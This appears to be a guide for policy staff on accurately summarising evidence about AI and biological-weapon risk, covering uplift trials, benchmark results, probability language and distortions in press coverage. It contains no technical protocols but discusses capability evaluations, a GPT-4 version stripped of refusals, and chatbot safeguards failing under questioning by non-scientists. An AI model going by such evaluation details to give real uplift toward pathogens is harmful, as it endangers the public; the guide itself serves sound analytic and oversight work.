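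Summaries by academics can go wrong too. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, is mostly careful but makes two mistakes. It describes all 153 participants as undergraduates, and it presents the 1.4 figure as an improvement in step-by-step progress, when it is an estimate of success on whole tasks. Neither mistake matters much on a blog, but in a memo the second could lead a member to cite the figure for step-by-step progress, which the researchers did not measure that way.

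### Three versions

A member who may have to repeat the result aloud needs one sentence:

> In a 2025 trial, beginners with AI chatbots completed a set of virus-production tasks about as often as beginners with only the internet, but so few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a real advantage.

"About as often" describes what happened in the trial, while "no more likely" would be a claim about AI's true effect, which the trial could not settle. The sentence leaves out the interval, the supplied lab and the harmless virus, which a member doesn't need unless someone asks. But a busy speaker may drop the second half. If that seems likely, the writer can put the limit first: "A 2025 trial was too small to settle whether AI helps beginners produce a virus."

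The staffer who prepares the member needs enough to answer two or three questions:

> Active Site, a research non-profit, gave 153 people with little lab experience eight weeks to attempt tasks based on the steps for producing a virus. They had a fully equipped lab and low-risk materials. Half could use the leading AI models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and half had the internet alone. Four of 77 people with AI finished all three core tasks, compared with five of 76 without it. That difference could easily be luck, and the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The result does suggest that AI did not enable most beginners to finish. People with AI tended to get further through the intermediate steps. The trial did not cover trained scientists, dangerous viruses, AI models released after August 2025 or the task of obtaining materials. AI companies paid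 for part of the trial through an industry body.

The commonest errors come from pushing the result too far in one direction. In these two examples, the faulty words are in bold.

> Too reassuring: "A rigorous trial **proved that AI does not help** amateurs **make biological weapons**."

The trial was rigorous, but it did not detect an effect, which is weaker than showing that none exists. No participant tried to make a weapon. The sentence also has no date, so it seems to cover every model released since the trial.

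> Too alarming: "AI makes amateurs **40 percent more likely to build a virus**."

The 40 percent figure comes from the 1.4 estimate, which is a post-hoc result for one typical task, with an interval that includes a 26 percent fall. The AI group did slightly worse on the core tasks combined. To include the evidence that AI helped, a writer could say that "people with AI got further, though no more of them finished".

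### When a later analysis changes the explanation

On 6 November 2026 the biosecurity group SecureBio published an analysis, done with RAND, of what participants had asked the AI models and what the models had answered. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concentrated on choosing the right materials and a suitable method, a part of the DNA-assembly task that needs no lab work. People had expected AI to be particularly good at this part.

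In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have chosen correctly, but only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that most had failed at the practical work. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked the lab notebooks, they found that many of the 56 had ordered several materials, only some of them right, and had then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had a workable plan in their final attempt. The success rate among people who began the lab work with a workable plan was therefore 41 percent (12 of 29), not 21 percent (12 of 56).

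The 41 percent figure probably overestimates how well the others would have done with better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that people with the wrong plan might have failed in the lab anyway. Those who found the right plan may also have been more capable already. SecureBio and RAND staff had helped with the trial's design and operations, so this second look came from people close to the trial.

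The new analysis changes the likely reason for the result, which is still four of 77 against five of 76. After the trial appeared, some people argued that AI had failed because hands-on skill cannot be learned from text. The transcripts suggest that bad advice was also a large part of the problem. Hong and colleagues had already reported that the models often gave wrong answers on this task, but the new analysis shows how many people those answers may have affected.

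This matters to an official who wants to know how long the trial's result will remain reassuring. Better chatbots might make little difference if beginners mainly lacked hands-on skill, but the next generation of models could remove much of the obstacle if the main problem was bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle poorly written questions better, and they infer that a new trial could find more uplift. That is reasonable, but better answers do not guarantee that more beginners would finish the lab work.

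SecureBio had also questioned the importance of hands-on skill a week earlier. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that beginners can learn basic techniques in days or weeks, while expert judgement takes years and may not be necessary to cause harm. The trial partly supports this argument, since more than half of the internet-only group grew cells, far more than the researchers had expected. But much of the paper's evidence concerns biology graduates and students in competitions, most of whom presumably had teachers, so it is less convincing for someone working alone. Most participants in the trial also failed the other two core tasks.

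The member's sentence can stay as it is, because it makes no claim about why AI did not help more. The staffer's paragraph needs an addition:

> A November 2026 analysis found that the AI models often gave wrong advice at one planning step. Newer models may do better, but this trial cannot show whether that would help more beginners finish.

### Keeping the sentence current

According to Hindustan Times, Active Site scheduled a follow-up trial for later in 2026. It does not appear to have published results by early November, when Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials of more advanced models as yet to come. Anyone using the 2025 result should check for the follow-up's results before each briefing.

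Some delay is unavoidable. METR reports that setting up the trial took a team of four more than a year, and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. In its commentary, METR proposes running large trials about every six months to check the faster benchmark tests that companies use for each release. It thinks the main obstacle is finding people who can run such trials. Money is less of a problem, since this trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million spent on one leading biology benchmark. The proposal assumes that a company can tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. METR accepts that this fails for models that can't be withdrawn, such as those the public can download.

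METR also recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need, because good filters take months to build. The trial did not test this recommendation, so even a writer who agrees with it should leave it out of the sentence that reports the result.

If a 2026 trial finds a clear benefit, the sentence about the 2025 result will still be true but will mislead anyone who reads it alone. The writer should lead with the new result and use the old one for comparison, after checking that the two trials used similar participants and tasks. If the new participants had spent a year in a lab, for example, that experience, and not just the newer models, could explain a rise from 5 to 20 percent.

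## Stating probability, confidence and rare severe outcomes

No trial can measure how likely a biological attack using AI is, so any estimate has to be a judgement. Experts usually give it in words, for example by calling an attack "unlikely" or saying that AI "could" help with one. Readers attach very different numbers to these words, and often neither they nor the experts notice.

### What readers understand by "unlikely" and "could"

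In the best-known example, a US intelligence estimate from March 1951 called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

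That is one man's memory of one document, but a survey in the 1960s found the same problem. For *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 officers on policy staffs what odds they attached to common phrases. He counted a consensus on a phrase if at least 70 percent of answers fell within 10 percentage points of the most common one. "Probably" easily met that standard and "unlikely" met it too, with odds of around 20 percent, but "could", "might" and "possibly" did not.

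The most common answer for each of those three words was 50 percent. A writer who claims that "AI could help someone make a weapon" may only mean that it is not impossible, while some readers will hear an even chance. The survey may exaggerate how many do, because Wark recorded the midpoint when someone marked a range. A person who thought "possibly" covered everything from 10 to 90 percent counted as 50. Kent wanted analysts to keep "possible" for events whose odds they could not estimate, and never to add "serious" or "distinct" to it. A writer can follow his rule by stating that nobody has a good estimate.

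Later experiments found that readers misinterpret even "likely" and "unlikely" in real reports. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 volunteers sentences from a 2007 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC uses "very likely" for a chance above 90 percent, but a quarter of the volunteers took it to mean less than 70 percent. It uses "very unlikely" for a chance under 10 percent, but the median estimate among readers who saw no numbers beside the words was 33 percent. Some of the sentences contained double negatives, which probably added to the confusion.

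*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a much larger study that found the same pattern. Across almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages, people in all 25 samples read the terms as closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. A writer who calls a catastrophe "very unlikely" may therefore alarm readers more than the evidence justifies.

Readers rarely discover these differences for themselves. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, each person tends to interpret a word such as "likely" consistently, but different people interpret it quite differently.

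The best-tested remedy is to put the numbers next to the words. This reduced the share of estimates outside the IPCC's ranges from 53 to 41 percent in the 2009 experiment. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger improvement among 924 members of the public who read sentences from US intelligence reports. The average overlap between a reader's range and the official one was 32 percent with words alone and 66 percent with the official range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20 percent)". With a link to a table of definitions, the overlap was only 39 percent. Fewer than half of the readers who had the link opened it, so a glossary at the back of a brief is unlikely to help much.

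Numbers also reduce the effect of a phrase's tone. Wintle and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it had "some possibility" of working as when its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". A separate group had given both phrases the same probability. Kent's solution was to state both sides. A writer who calls an attack "unlikely" and means a 25 percent chance should add that there is about one chance in four that it happens.

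Kent's opponents, whom he called the "poets", thought that numbers gave language a false precision. A guess of 37 percent does look like a measurement, but a range such as 30 to 45 percent avoids most of the problem. Wintle and colleagues also cite a Canadian intelligence unit that put numbers in its reports for eight years. Its analysts resisted at first and then got used to it, according to the man who promoted the change. None of these experiments tested legislators, and the closest group, Wark's policy officers, answered some sixty years ago. But adding a range takes only a few characters and seems unlikely to confuse a member of Congress more than the word alone.

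### Two official scales

Staff who have worked in national security may already know a standard scale for expressing probability. The American scale is in *Analytic Standards* (2015) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), usually called Intelligence Community Directive 203 or ICD 203. Britain's "probability yardstick" is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

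| US term (ICD 203) | US range | UK term (yardstick) | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
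| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The two scales mostly agree, but a 42 percent chance is "unlikely" on the US scale and a "realistic possibility" on the UK one. Other bodies' scales differ more. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists a NATO scale on which "likely" means 60 to 90 percent and an IPCC scale on which it means 66 to 100 percent. A writer who uses one of these scales should therefore name it and still give the percentage range each time a term from it appears.

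*Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) proposes changing the scales so that the ranges match how people already use the words. When Budescu's team checked such ranges against the answers of British and Australian readers, about 40 percent of interpretations matched, compared with 26 percent for the IPCC's ranges, so most readers would still misunderstand.

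Readers also can't safely assume that an intelligence report follows the official scale. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used it. The analyst thinks the scale's seven bands are too many and proposes four.

Neither scale works well for rare catastrophes. The American scale starts at 1 percent, and the lowest British band covers everything up to about 5 percent. The British scale would therefore describe both a pandemic with a 1-in-20 chance and one with a 1-in-10,000 chance as a "remote chance", although the first is 500 times as likely. Writers need to use a number for any probability below 1 percent.

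### Separating likelihood from confidence

Likelihood is the chance that something will happen, and confidence is how good the basis is for estimating that chance. A fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, and anyone can give that figure with high confidence. Someone who knows nothing about two football teams might also give the home side a 50 percent chance, but with low confidence, since a glance at the league table could change the estimate.

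British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the information they have, how rigorously they have analysed it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. On AI and biology, the rating will often be lower even when a study is good, because the models change so quickly.

ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The reason is easy to see in an example with an invented estimate:

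> Confusing: "We have low confidence that AI is likely to help beginners finish these tasks next year."

> A clearer version is "AI is likely (55–80 percent) to help beginners finish these tasks next year. We have low confidence in this estimate because the largest trial tested models from 2025. A new trial could change the estimate."

A hurried reader could take the first version to mean that AI probably won't help. The second also explains why confidence is low and what would change the estimate, as ODNI asks its analysts to do. The National Intelligence University notes that the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which proved badly wrong, used confidence language without explaining it. That estimate and the 9/11 attacks led Congress to pass a 2004 law requiring evaluators to check whether intelligence reports express uncertainty properly.

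### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Researchers sometimes leave out uncertainty for fear that officials will stop listening. Experiments with the public suggest that stating uncertainty reduces trust only slightly, at least when it is given as a numerical range. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports this result from four experiments and a field test on the BBC News website, which used short news-style texts on subjects that included climate change and immigration. People's existing beliefs affected how far they trusted the facts, but not how they responded to the uncertainty.

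Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same when they tested COVID-19 figures on 10,519 people. Giving a range may have made the number seem slightly less trustworthy, but it made no difference to trust in the source. Trust in the source matters more to a researcher who hopes to brief the same office again.

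Both studies tested members of the public and concerned uncertainty about existing facts, such as how many people have a disease. A legislator who needs a figure for a speech may be less patient with a range, and a forecast of a catastrophe differs from a statistic with a margin of error. The results are still a good reason not to hide uncertainty by default, especially since an official who later discovers a hidden range has much more reason to lose trust than one who was given it at the start.

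### Two calculations

All the figures under this heading are invented. Suppose a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. The chance of avoiding it for one year is 99 percent, and the chance of avoiding it for ten years is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times:

- 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904, or a 90.4 percent chance of no disaster in ten years.
- 1 − 0.904 = 0.096, or a 9.6 percent chance of at least one.

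Stating a risk of 1 percent a year as 9.6 percent a decade makes it sound less negligible to many people. The period should match how long the decision will apply, so an official writing a rule that will probably last ten years needs the ten-year figure. A writer who switches to a longer period only to make the number bigger is manipulating the reader.

The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same and that each year is independent of the others. Neither assumption is safe when AI models are improving. The ten-year figure also depends on where the 1 percent comes from. For example, experts might think there is a 10 percent chance that a danger is real and that, if it is, it has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster each year. The risk in the first year is still 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1), but over ten years it is about 6.5 percent instead of 9.6, because there is a 90 percent chance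 that the danger does not exist and would never cause a disaster. In a briefing, it is enough to add "if the risk stayed at 1 percent a year".

A writer who says that AI doubles a risk should give the starting and final figures, with the same denominator. A risk that rises from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000 has doubled, and so has a risk that rises from 10 percent to 20 percent, but the first increase is 1 chance in 100,000 and the second is 10,000 chances in 100,000. Without the figures, a reader cannot tell which increase the writer means. If nobody knows the starting figure, the writer should say so.

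### Presenting a rare catastrophe

Multiplying the chance of a rare disaster by the harm it would do gives an average that is useful for comparing budgets but hides how severe the disaster would be. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an event has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year and would kill a million people. The average is 1,000 deaths a year, so a measure that halved the risk would save an average of 500 lives a year. But in any given year, the event would kill either nobody or a million people. An official who hears only the average will picture a steady, moderate problem like road accidents.

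It is better to give the chance, the period and the size of the harm together, followed by the chance that the event does not happen: "There is about a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an event that would kill a million people, and a 999-in-1,000 chance that it does not happen." Describing the deaths at length and putting the probability in a footnote hides how rare the event is. If the only description of the risk is "remote", readers cannot tell how bad the event would be, and they disagree about what such words mean when the consequences are severe.

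For the Forecasting Research Institute study *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Before respondents knew the result of the Active Site trial, their median forecast was that 12 percent of the internet-only group and 27 percent of the AI group would finish the core tasks. The actual figures were about 7 and 5 percent, respectively.

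Writing that "experts predicted 27 percent" would be slightly wrong, because that median includes the superforecasters, who were closer at 8 and 16 percent. The virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 percent. The groups were small, so the differences between them may be partly due to luck.

The survey also asked for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. "Human-caused" included laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The median answer was 0.3 percent, or 3 in 1,000. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a 200-fold difference, so quoting the median alone hides how much the respondents disagreed.

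Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the group's median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Parry and colleagues then asked them to imagine a 2026 trial in which 25 percent of the AI group and 5 percent of the internet group succeeded. Their median estimate of the chance of an outbreak was 0.7 percent given this fivefold uplift and 0.3 percent if only 5 percent of the AI group succeeded, a difference Parry and colleagues describe as a doubling.

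The increase is four chances in 1,000. It is less than fivefold, presumably because many routes to an outbreak, including accidents in professional laboratories, do not depend on beginners. The forecast also doesn't show that AI would cause the whole increase. Someone who learned that beginners had become five times as successful would probably conclude that AI was also advancing quickly in other ways, and might raise their estimate partly for that reason.

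Staff could write, "In a survey of 77 forecasters and specialists, the median estimate was a 3-in-1,000 chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether deliberate or accidental, that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The estimates varied enormously. If a new trial found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed in the lab, the median would be about 7 in 1,000."

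Forecasts like these can support a claim about what informed people believe and what evidence would change their minds. They are also a reasonable argument for funding another trial, since the people surveyed would take its result seriously. They cannot support a cost-benefit analysis that depends on the risk being 0.3 percent rather than 0.03 percent. Events will not settle the matter soon, because a 2028 without an outbreak would fit a forecast of 0.005 percent and a forecast of 1 percent almost equally well.

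The forecasts could also be too high or too low. The forecasters overestimated AI in the 2025 trial. After learning its results, they expected only 7 percent of an AI group to succeed in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. But Parry and colleagues point out that AI benchmark scores have been rising faster than most forecasters expected in the near term. The ten-year calculation should not be applied to the 0.3 percent, because the survey asked about 2028 alone.

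### What developers mean by "cannot rule out"

AI companies publish policies that set thresholds for dangerous abilities, and they promise stronger safeguards for any model that reaches one. A biological threshold usually describes a type of user and an amount of help, such as serious help for people with little scientific training who want to make a weapon. After testing a model, a company may conclude that the model is below the threshold, that it has reached the threshold, or that the tests have not settled the question, which is what "cannot rule out" means.

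Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. Benchmark results influenced these decisions. Anthropic said its aim was "not alarmism".

The phrase "cannot rule out" doesn't state a probability. A company could use it while believing that the chance was 2 percent or 60 percent. Ruling something out also requires very strong evidence. Even the Active Site trial could not exclude a doubling of the completion rate, and a company that has to test a model shortly before release will rarely have stronger evidence than that. The phrase may therefore appear in the documents for many capable models, and this does not prove that a new model is much more dangerous than the last.

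A precaution has to be judged on what people knew when they took it. The Active Site results came out in 2026, after the companies had made their decisions, so it would be unfair to cite them as proof that the companies overreacted. A stronger criticism is that a legislator learns very little from the phrase. It also lets a company appear both powerful and responsible, so an official should ask for the test results behind it.

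A sentence reporting a finding should also say what type of user it applies to. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic found that its Mythos and Opus models helped PhD-level biologists work faster and write better laboratory plans than colleagues who had only the internet, though every plan still contained errors that would have made it fail. Because this evidence is about experts, it doesn't show whether a beginner would make any progress with the models.

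An accurate plain version of the 2025 statements might be:

> "In 2025 three leading AI companies strengthened safeguards as a precaution because their tests could not rule out that their models could give beginners serious help towards a biological weapon. The companies had not established that the models could give such help."

This wording applies only to 2025. A memo about a later model should start from that model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, in September 2026. The writer needs to find out which threshold the company assessed and for which users, whether the safeguards were on during the tests, and whether the company judged the threshold reached, not reached or unsettled. If the answer is "unsettled", the most useful question an official can ask the company is what test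 result would have ruled out the danger.

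## How claims about AI and biology change meaning on the way to policymakers

Legislators rarely hear about a study from the people who ran it. The result usually passes through an abstract, a press release, a news story and perhaps a think-tank article before a staffer puts it in a memo, and its meaning can change at any of these steps. Some changes make AI sound more dangerous than the study showed, and others less. In several cases the first change came in the researchers' own abstract or publicity, so a staffer who only compared the news story with the abstract would have missed it.

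### A test of knowledge becomes laboratory skill

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a benchmark of questions about practical problems in virology. Its best-known result is that o3, an OpenAI model, outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a review of AI models in science, reports that o3 scored 43.8 percent on the test's 322 questions, while virologists with internet access scored 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties.

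The 94 percent is therefore the share of experts whom o3 beat. Readers can easily mistake it for the model's score, which was less than half that. The model and the experts both scored low partly because the format is strict. A correct answer means picking out every true statement from a list of four to ten, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which also used the VCT. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask a colleague, though they probably would at work.

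Some of the coverage described this test as lab work, although it was a set of questions and nobody handled a sample. Chow's TIME article *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* begins by saying that AI models outperform virologists "in problem-solving in wet labs". eWeek reported that AI had won at "specialized laboratory tasks", then quoted the study's description of the test as a set of questions. The questions do concern practical work, which partly excuses the journalists, but someone who can explain why an experiment failed may still be unable to carry it out.

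The claim was more accurate when it reached Congress. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* describes a December 2025 House subcommittee hearing on biosecurity and AI. In written testimony, Pannu (2025) told members that some models now outperform expert virologists on a benchmark that "specifically assesses virology knowledge", and including the word "knowledge" prevents the mistake.

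A newer model's score may not be comparable with o3's. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, gives results for only 107 of the 279 questions in the current version of the VCT, the ones that need no images. It also states that the test measures knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

Zhang and colleagues went further than a benchmark by testing what people could do with AI's help. They gave novices eight sets of biology tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours, and compared those who had several AI models with those who had only the internet. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the internet-only group (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. This is evidence of uplift, but the novices did every task on a computer.

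The paper's title includes the qualifier "in silico", meaning done on a computer. The last sentence of the abstract omits it and says that AI helps novices with "biological tasks previously reserved for trained practitioners". An official who reads only that sentence could easily picture a beginner at a laboratory bench.

The Active Site trial used AI models of about the same generation and found no clear advantage in completing laboratory work. The two results are compatible. Hong and colleagues caution that strong performance on tests of knowledge may overestimate how much AI helps in a physical lab. A memo that mentions one study should usually mention the other:

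> "With AI models from 2025, beginners did far better on difficult biology tasks on a computer, but a separate trial did not find that they completed more laboratory work."

"Far better" is safer than "four times as accurate" here. Zhang and colleagues describe a roughly fourfold rise on one benchmark as the most extreme case, and an overall figure would not normally exceed the most extreme one. The 4.16 may therefore compare the odds of a correct answer instead of scores. If it does, and novices without AI got 20 percent of answers right, novices with AI would get about 51 percent right, roughly two and a half times as many. The study was also small, with ten participants without a science background doing the written and multiple-choice tests and another 47 doing the longer coding tasks. Anyone who needs the exact multiple for a speech can ask the researchers what it measures.

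### "No difference found" becomes "no added risk"

In January 2024 RAND and OpenAI each published a study of whether chatbots helped people plan a biological attack or find the information for one. Neither reported a statistically significant benefit. Within months, people were citing the studies as evidence that chatbots added no risk.

The RAND study had 15 teams of three people, according to Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Each team wrote a plan for an attack, and experts scored how workable the plans were. In the main comparison, eight teams had a chatbot as well as the internet and four had the internet alone. So few teams could reveal only a large difference. The account of the result then changed in five steps:

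- The report compared plans. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism*, a forum post that quotes the report, says the plans made with and without AI were "statistically indistinguishable" in their average viability. None of them was workable.
- The abstract from RAND says that using the models "did not measurably change the risk of such an attack". A result about plans had become a result about attacks.
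- RAND's public conclusion, as Walsh quotes it, was that the models "do not increase the risk". The word "measurably" had gone, so a failure to detect a difference now sounded like proof that there was none. Walsh thinks this may overstate the results.
- NSCEB's *Risks of AIxBio* (2024), a staff paper from a commission that Congress created to study biotechnology, cites RAND for the statement that "at this time" chatbots do not significantly increase the risk of someone creating a bioweapon.
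- ITIF's *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats Is a Lesson* (2024), an article by a technology think tank, quotes the staff paper's sentence without "at this time" and uses it to argue against early regulation.

ITIF presents the RAND study and the commission's paper as two assessments that agree, but the commission's paper relied partly on the RAND study. The paper also states that it does not necessarily represent the commission's official position. An official who hears that RAND and a congressional commission reached the same conclusion should ask whether the commission did any of its own research.

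Some of RAND's more useful findings did not spread as widely. The researchers added a team with long experience of using chatbots, and its plans scored almost twice as high as those of the corresponding teams. The researchers concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had AI. DailyAI reported that Christopher Mouton, who led the study, also warned that future models might succeed where the current ones had failed.

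It is better to cite a study by name and year than to write "RAND says," because RAND's researchers do not all say the same thing. Two of them helped write *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (2024), a comment in Nature that urged governments to move faster on testing and safeguards. In December 2025, RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, in which Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue for the claim in the title. A legislator who cites RAND for the opposite claim could be contradicted at a hearing.

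OpenAI's larger study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students on five written research tasks, each about a different stage of creating a biological threat. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. The biologists given GPT-4 had a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Experts scored the answers without knowing who had used AI. On a ten-point accuracy scale, AI raised the average score by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 points for the students.

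OpenAI summarised the study's result as "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy and added that the result was not conclusive. "At most" was already too strong, because it sets an upper limit, and OpenAI acknowledges that the study was too small to detect anything but very large effects.

Journalists then turned the small effect into a small probability. Bloomberg reported that GPT-4 posed "at most" a slight risk of helping people create threats. The headline *OpenAI says there’s only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons* made the change explicit, and The Independent's *ChatGPT creator building ‘early warning system’ for AI biological weapon* stated in its headline that OpenAI "says it probably won't happen". The study measured the quality of people's written answers, not the chance that anyone would make a weapon, and a small improvement could matter a great deal if it helped the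 wrong person.

### The dispute over OpenAI's statistics

The strongest public criticism of the study was that OpenAI had hidden a positive result by using the wrong test. A staffer who looks up the study will probably find this dispute, so it is worth understanding.

OpenAI compared the groups on five measures for each of five tasks, separately for biologists and students, which makes about 50 comparisons. At the usual 5 percent cut-off, that many comparisons would produce two or three false alarms on average even if AI made no difference. OpenAI therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the cut-off by the number of comparisons and would lower it to 0.1 percent for 50 comparisons. None of the differences passed the corrected test, but OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only that measure.

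Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that this footnote contained the real result. He thought the study needed no correction because it had one obvious question, whether AI makes people more accurate. He also pointed out that in an analysis of high scores, biologists with AI did better on all five tasks. He calculated that if AI made no difference, this would happen only once in 32 times, the same odds as five coins all landing tails.

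Marcus is right that accuracy was the natural main outcome, and that a small study cannot prove AI has no effect. His coin calculation is weaker, because the same 50 biologists did all five tasks. If the AI group happened to include a few stronger biologists, it would tend to do better on every task, so the five results are not separate coin tosses. He also points to one task where four of 25 biologists with AI reached a high score, compared with one of 25 without it. That is a difference of three people on a task he picked after seeing the results, and the correction is meant to discourage that kind of comparison.

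OpenAI partly agreed with its critic. It noted that standard statistical methods try to avoid false alarms, whereas in safety testing a missed danger may cost more. A clear way out would have been to name total accuracy as the primary endpoint before the study began. Some press coverage made the opposite mistake and reported that the footnote had found a "statistically significant" advantage, without the "if". A fair sentence would be:

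In a 2024 OpenAI study, people with GPT-4 gave slightly more accurate answers about creating a biological threat than people with only the internet. The study was too small to be conclusive, and it did not test whether people could make such a threat.

### A classroom exercise becomes general evidence

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes one hour of a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three groups of three or four people without scientific training asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named some viruses and outlined how a person might obtain them. According to the abstract, the results suggest that chatbots "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible", including to people with little lab experience.

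The methods section, near the end, calls the study "a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". The main text also says that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic. Most people read only the abstract, which includes neither limit.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) points out that the exercise had no comparison group. It therefore could not measure uplift, because the participants might have found the same information with a search engine. Marcus nevertheless says it reached a "somewhat similar conclusion" to his own reading of OpenAI's data, that AI helps experts more than the internet alone does. The class included no experts and no internet-only group, so Marcus was using an exercise meant to raise a concern as support for a measured effect.

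The exercise was still worth publishing. A few examples, without a comparison group, are enough to show that chatbots in 2023 would discuss these subjects with non-scientists and that their safeguards often failed. A memo can report both findings in those terms. It should not add that the participants "learned how to start a pandemic", because nobody tested whether the answers would have worked or whether the participants could have used them.

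### A virus that infects bacteria becomes a threat to people

In August 2026, Axios' *Now AI can create new viruses* reported that a team led by Stanford researchers had used AI to design a synthetic virus unlike any in nature. The article soon raises the "nightmare scenario" of deadly pathogens that nobody can stop. A reader who stops there will probably imagine a human disease.

The AI-designed viruses were bacteriophages, which infect bacteria, not people, according to a page from the University of Nebraska Medical Center. Researchers hope the work will lead to medical advances. The work doesn't show that AI could design a virus that harms people, or that a beginner could make any virus from a design.

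However, "it only infects bacteria" can be too reassuring, because the result shows that an AI model can write the complete genetic sequence of a working virus, a considerable advance on proposing a single protein. An accurate summary includes both the advance and its limit: "Scientists have used AI to design working viruses that infect bacteria. Nobody has shown publicly that the same method can produce a virus that infects people."

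That second sentence needs a date, because statements about what AI cannot do go out of date quickly. In January 2024, the NSCEB staff paper noted that researchers had used design tools to generate potentially risky sequences on a computer, but had not shown whether anyone could turn such sequences into a harmful agent. In December 2024, Peppin and colleagues wrote that the danger from design tools was "currently limited". They relied heavily on the weaknesses of AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, as a tool for finding drugs.

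The bacteriophage work does not disprove either statement, since the viruses were harmless to people. But anyone who took the statements to mean that AI designs rarely work outside a computer would now be mistaken. The NSCEB paper is more clearly out of date on chatbots. It listed no current concern about experts using them, which would be hard to defend after Anthropic's later tests with PhD-level biologists. A memo in late 2026 can cite the 2024 paper as a record of what people thought then, but not as a description of current models.

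### A forecast loses its date

According to ITIF, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress in 2023 that without additional guardrails, AI could "in the next few years" greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a large-scale biological attack. A writer who summarizes this forecast can change its meaning by leaving out the time frame, the condition about guardrails or the word "could".

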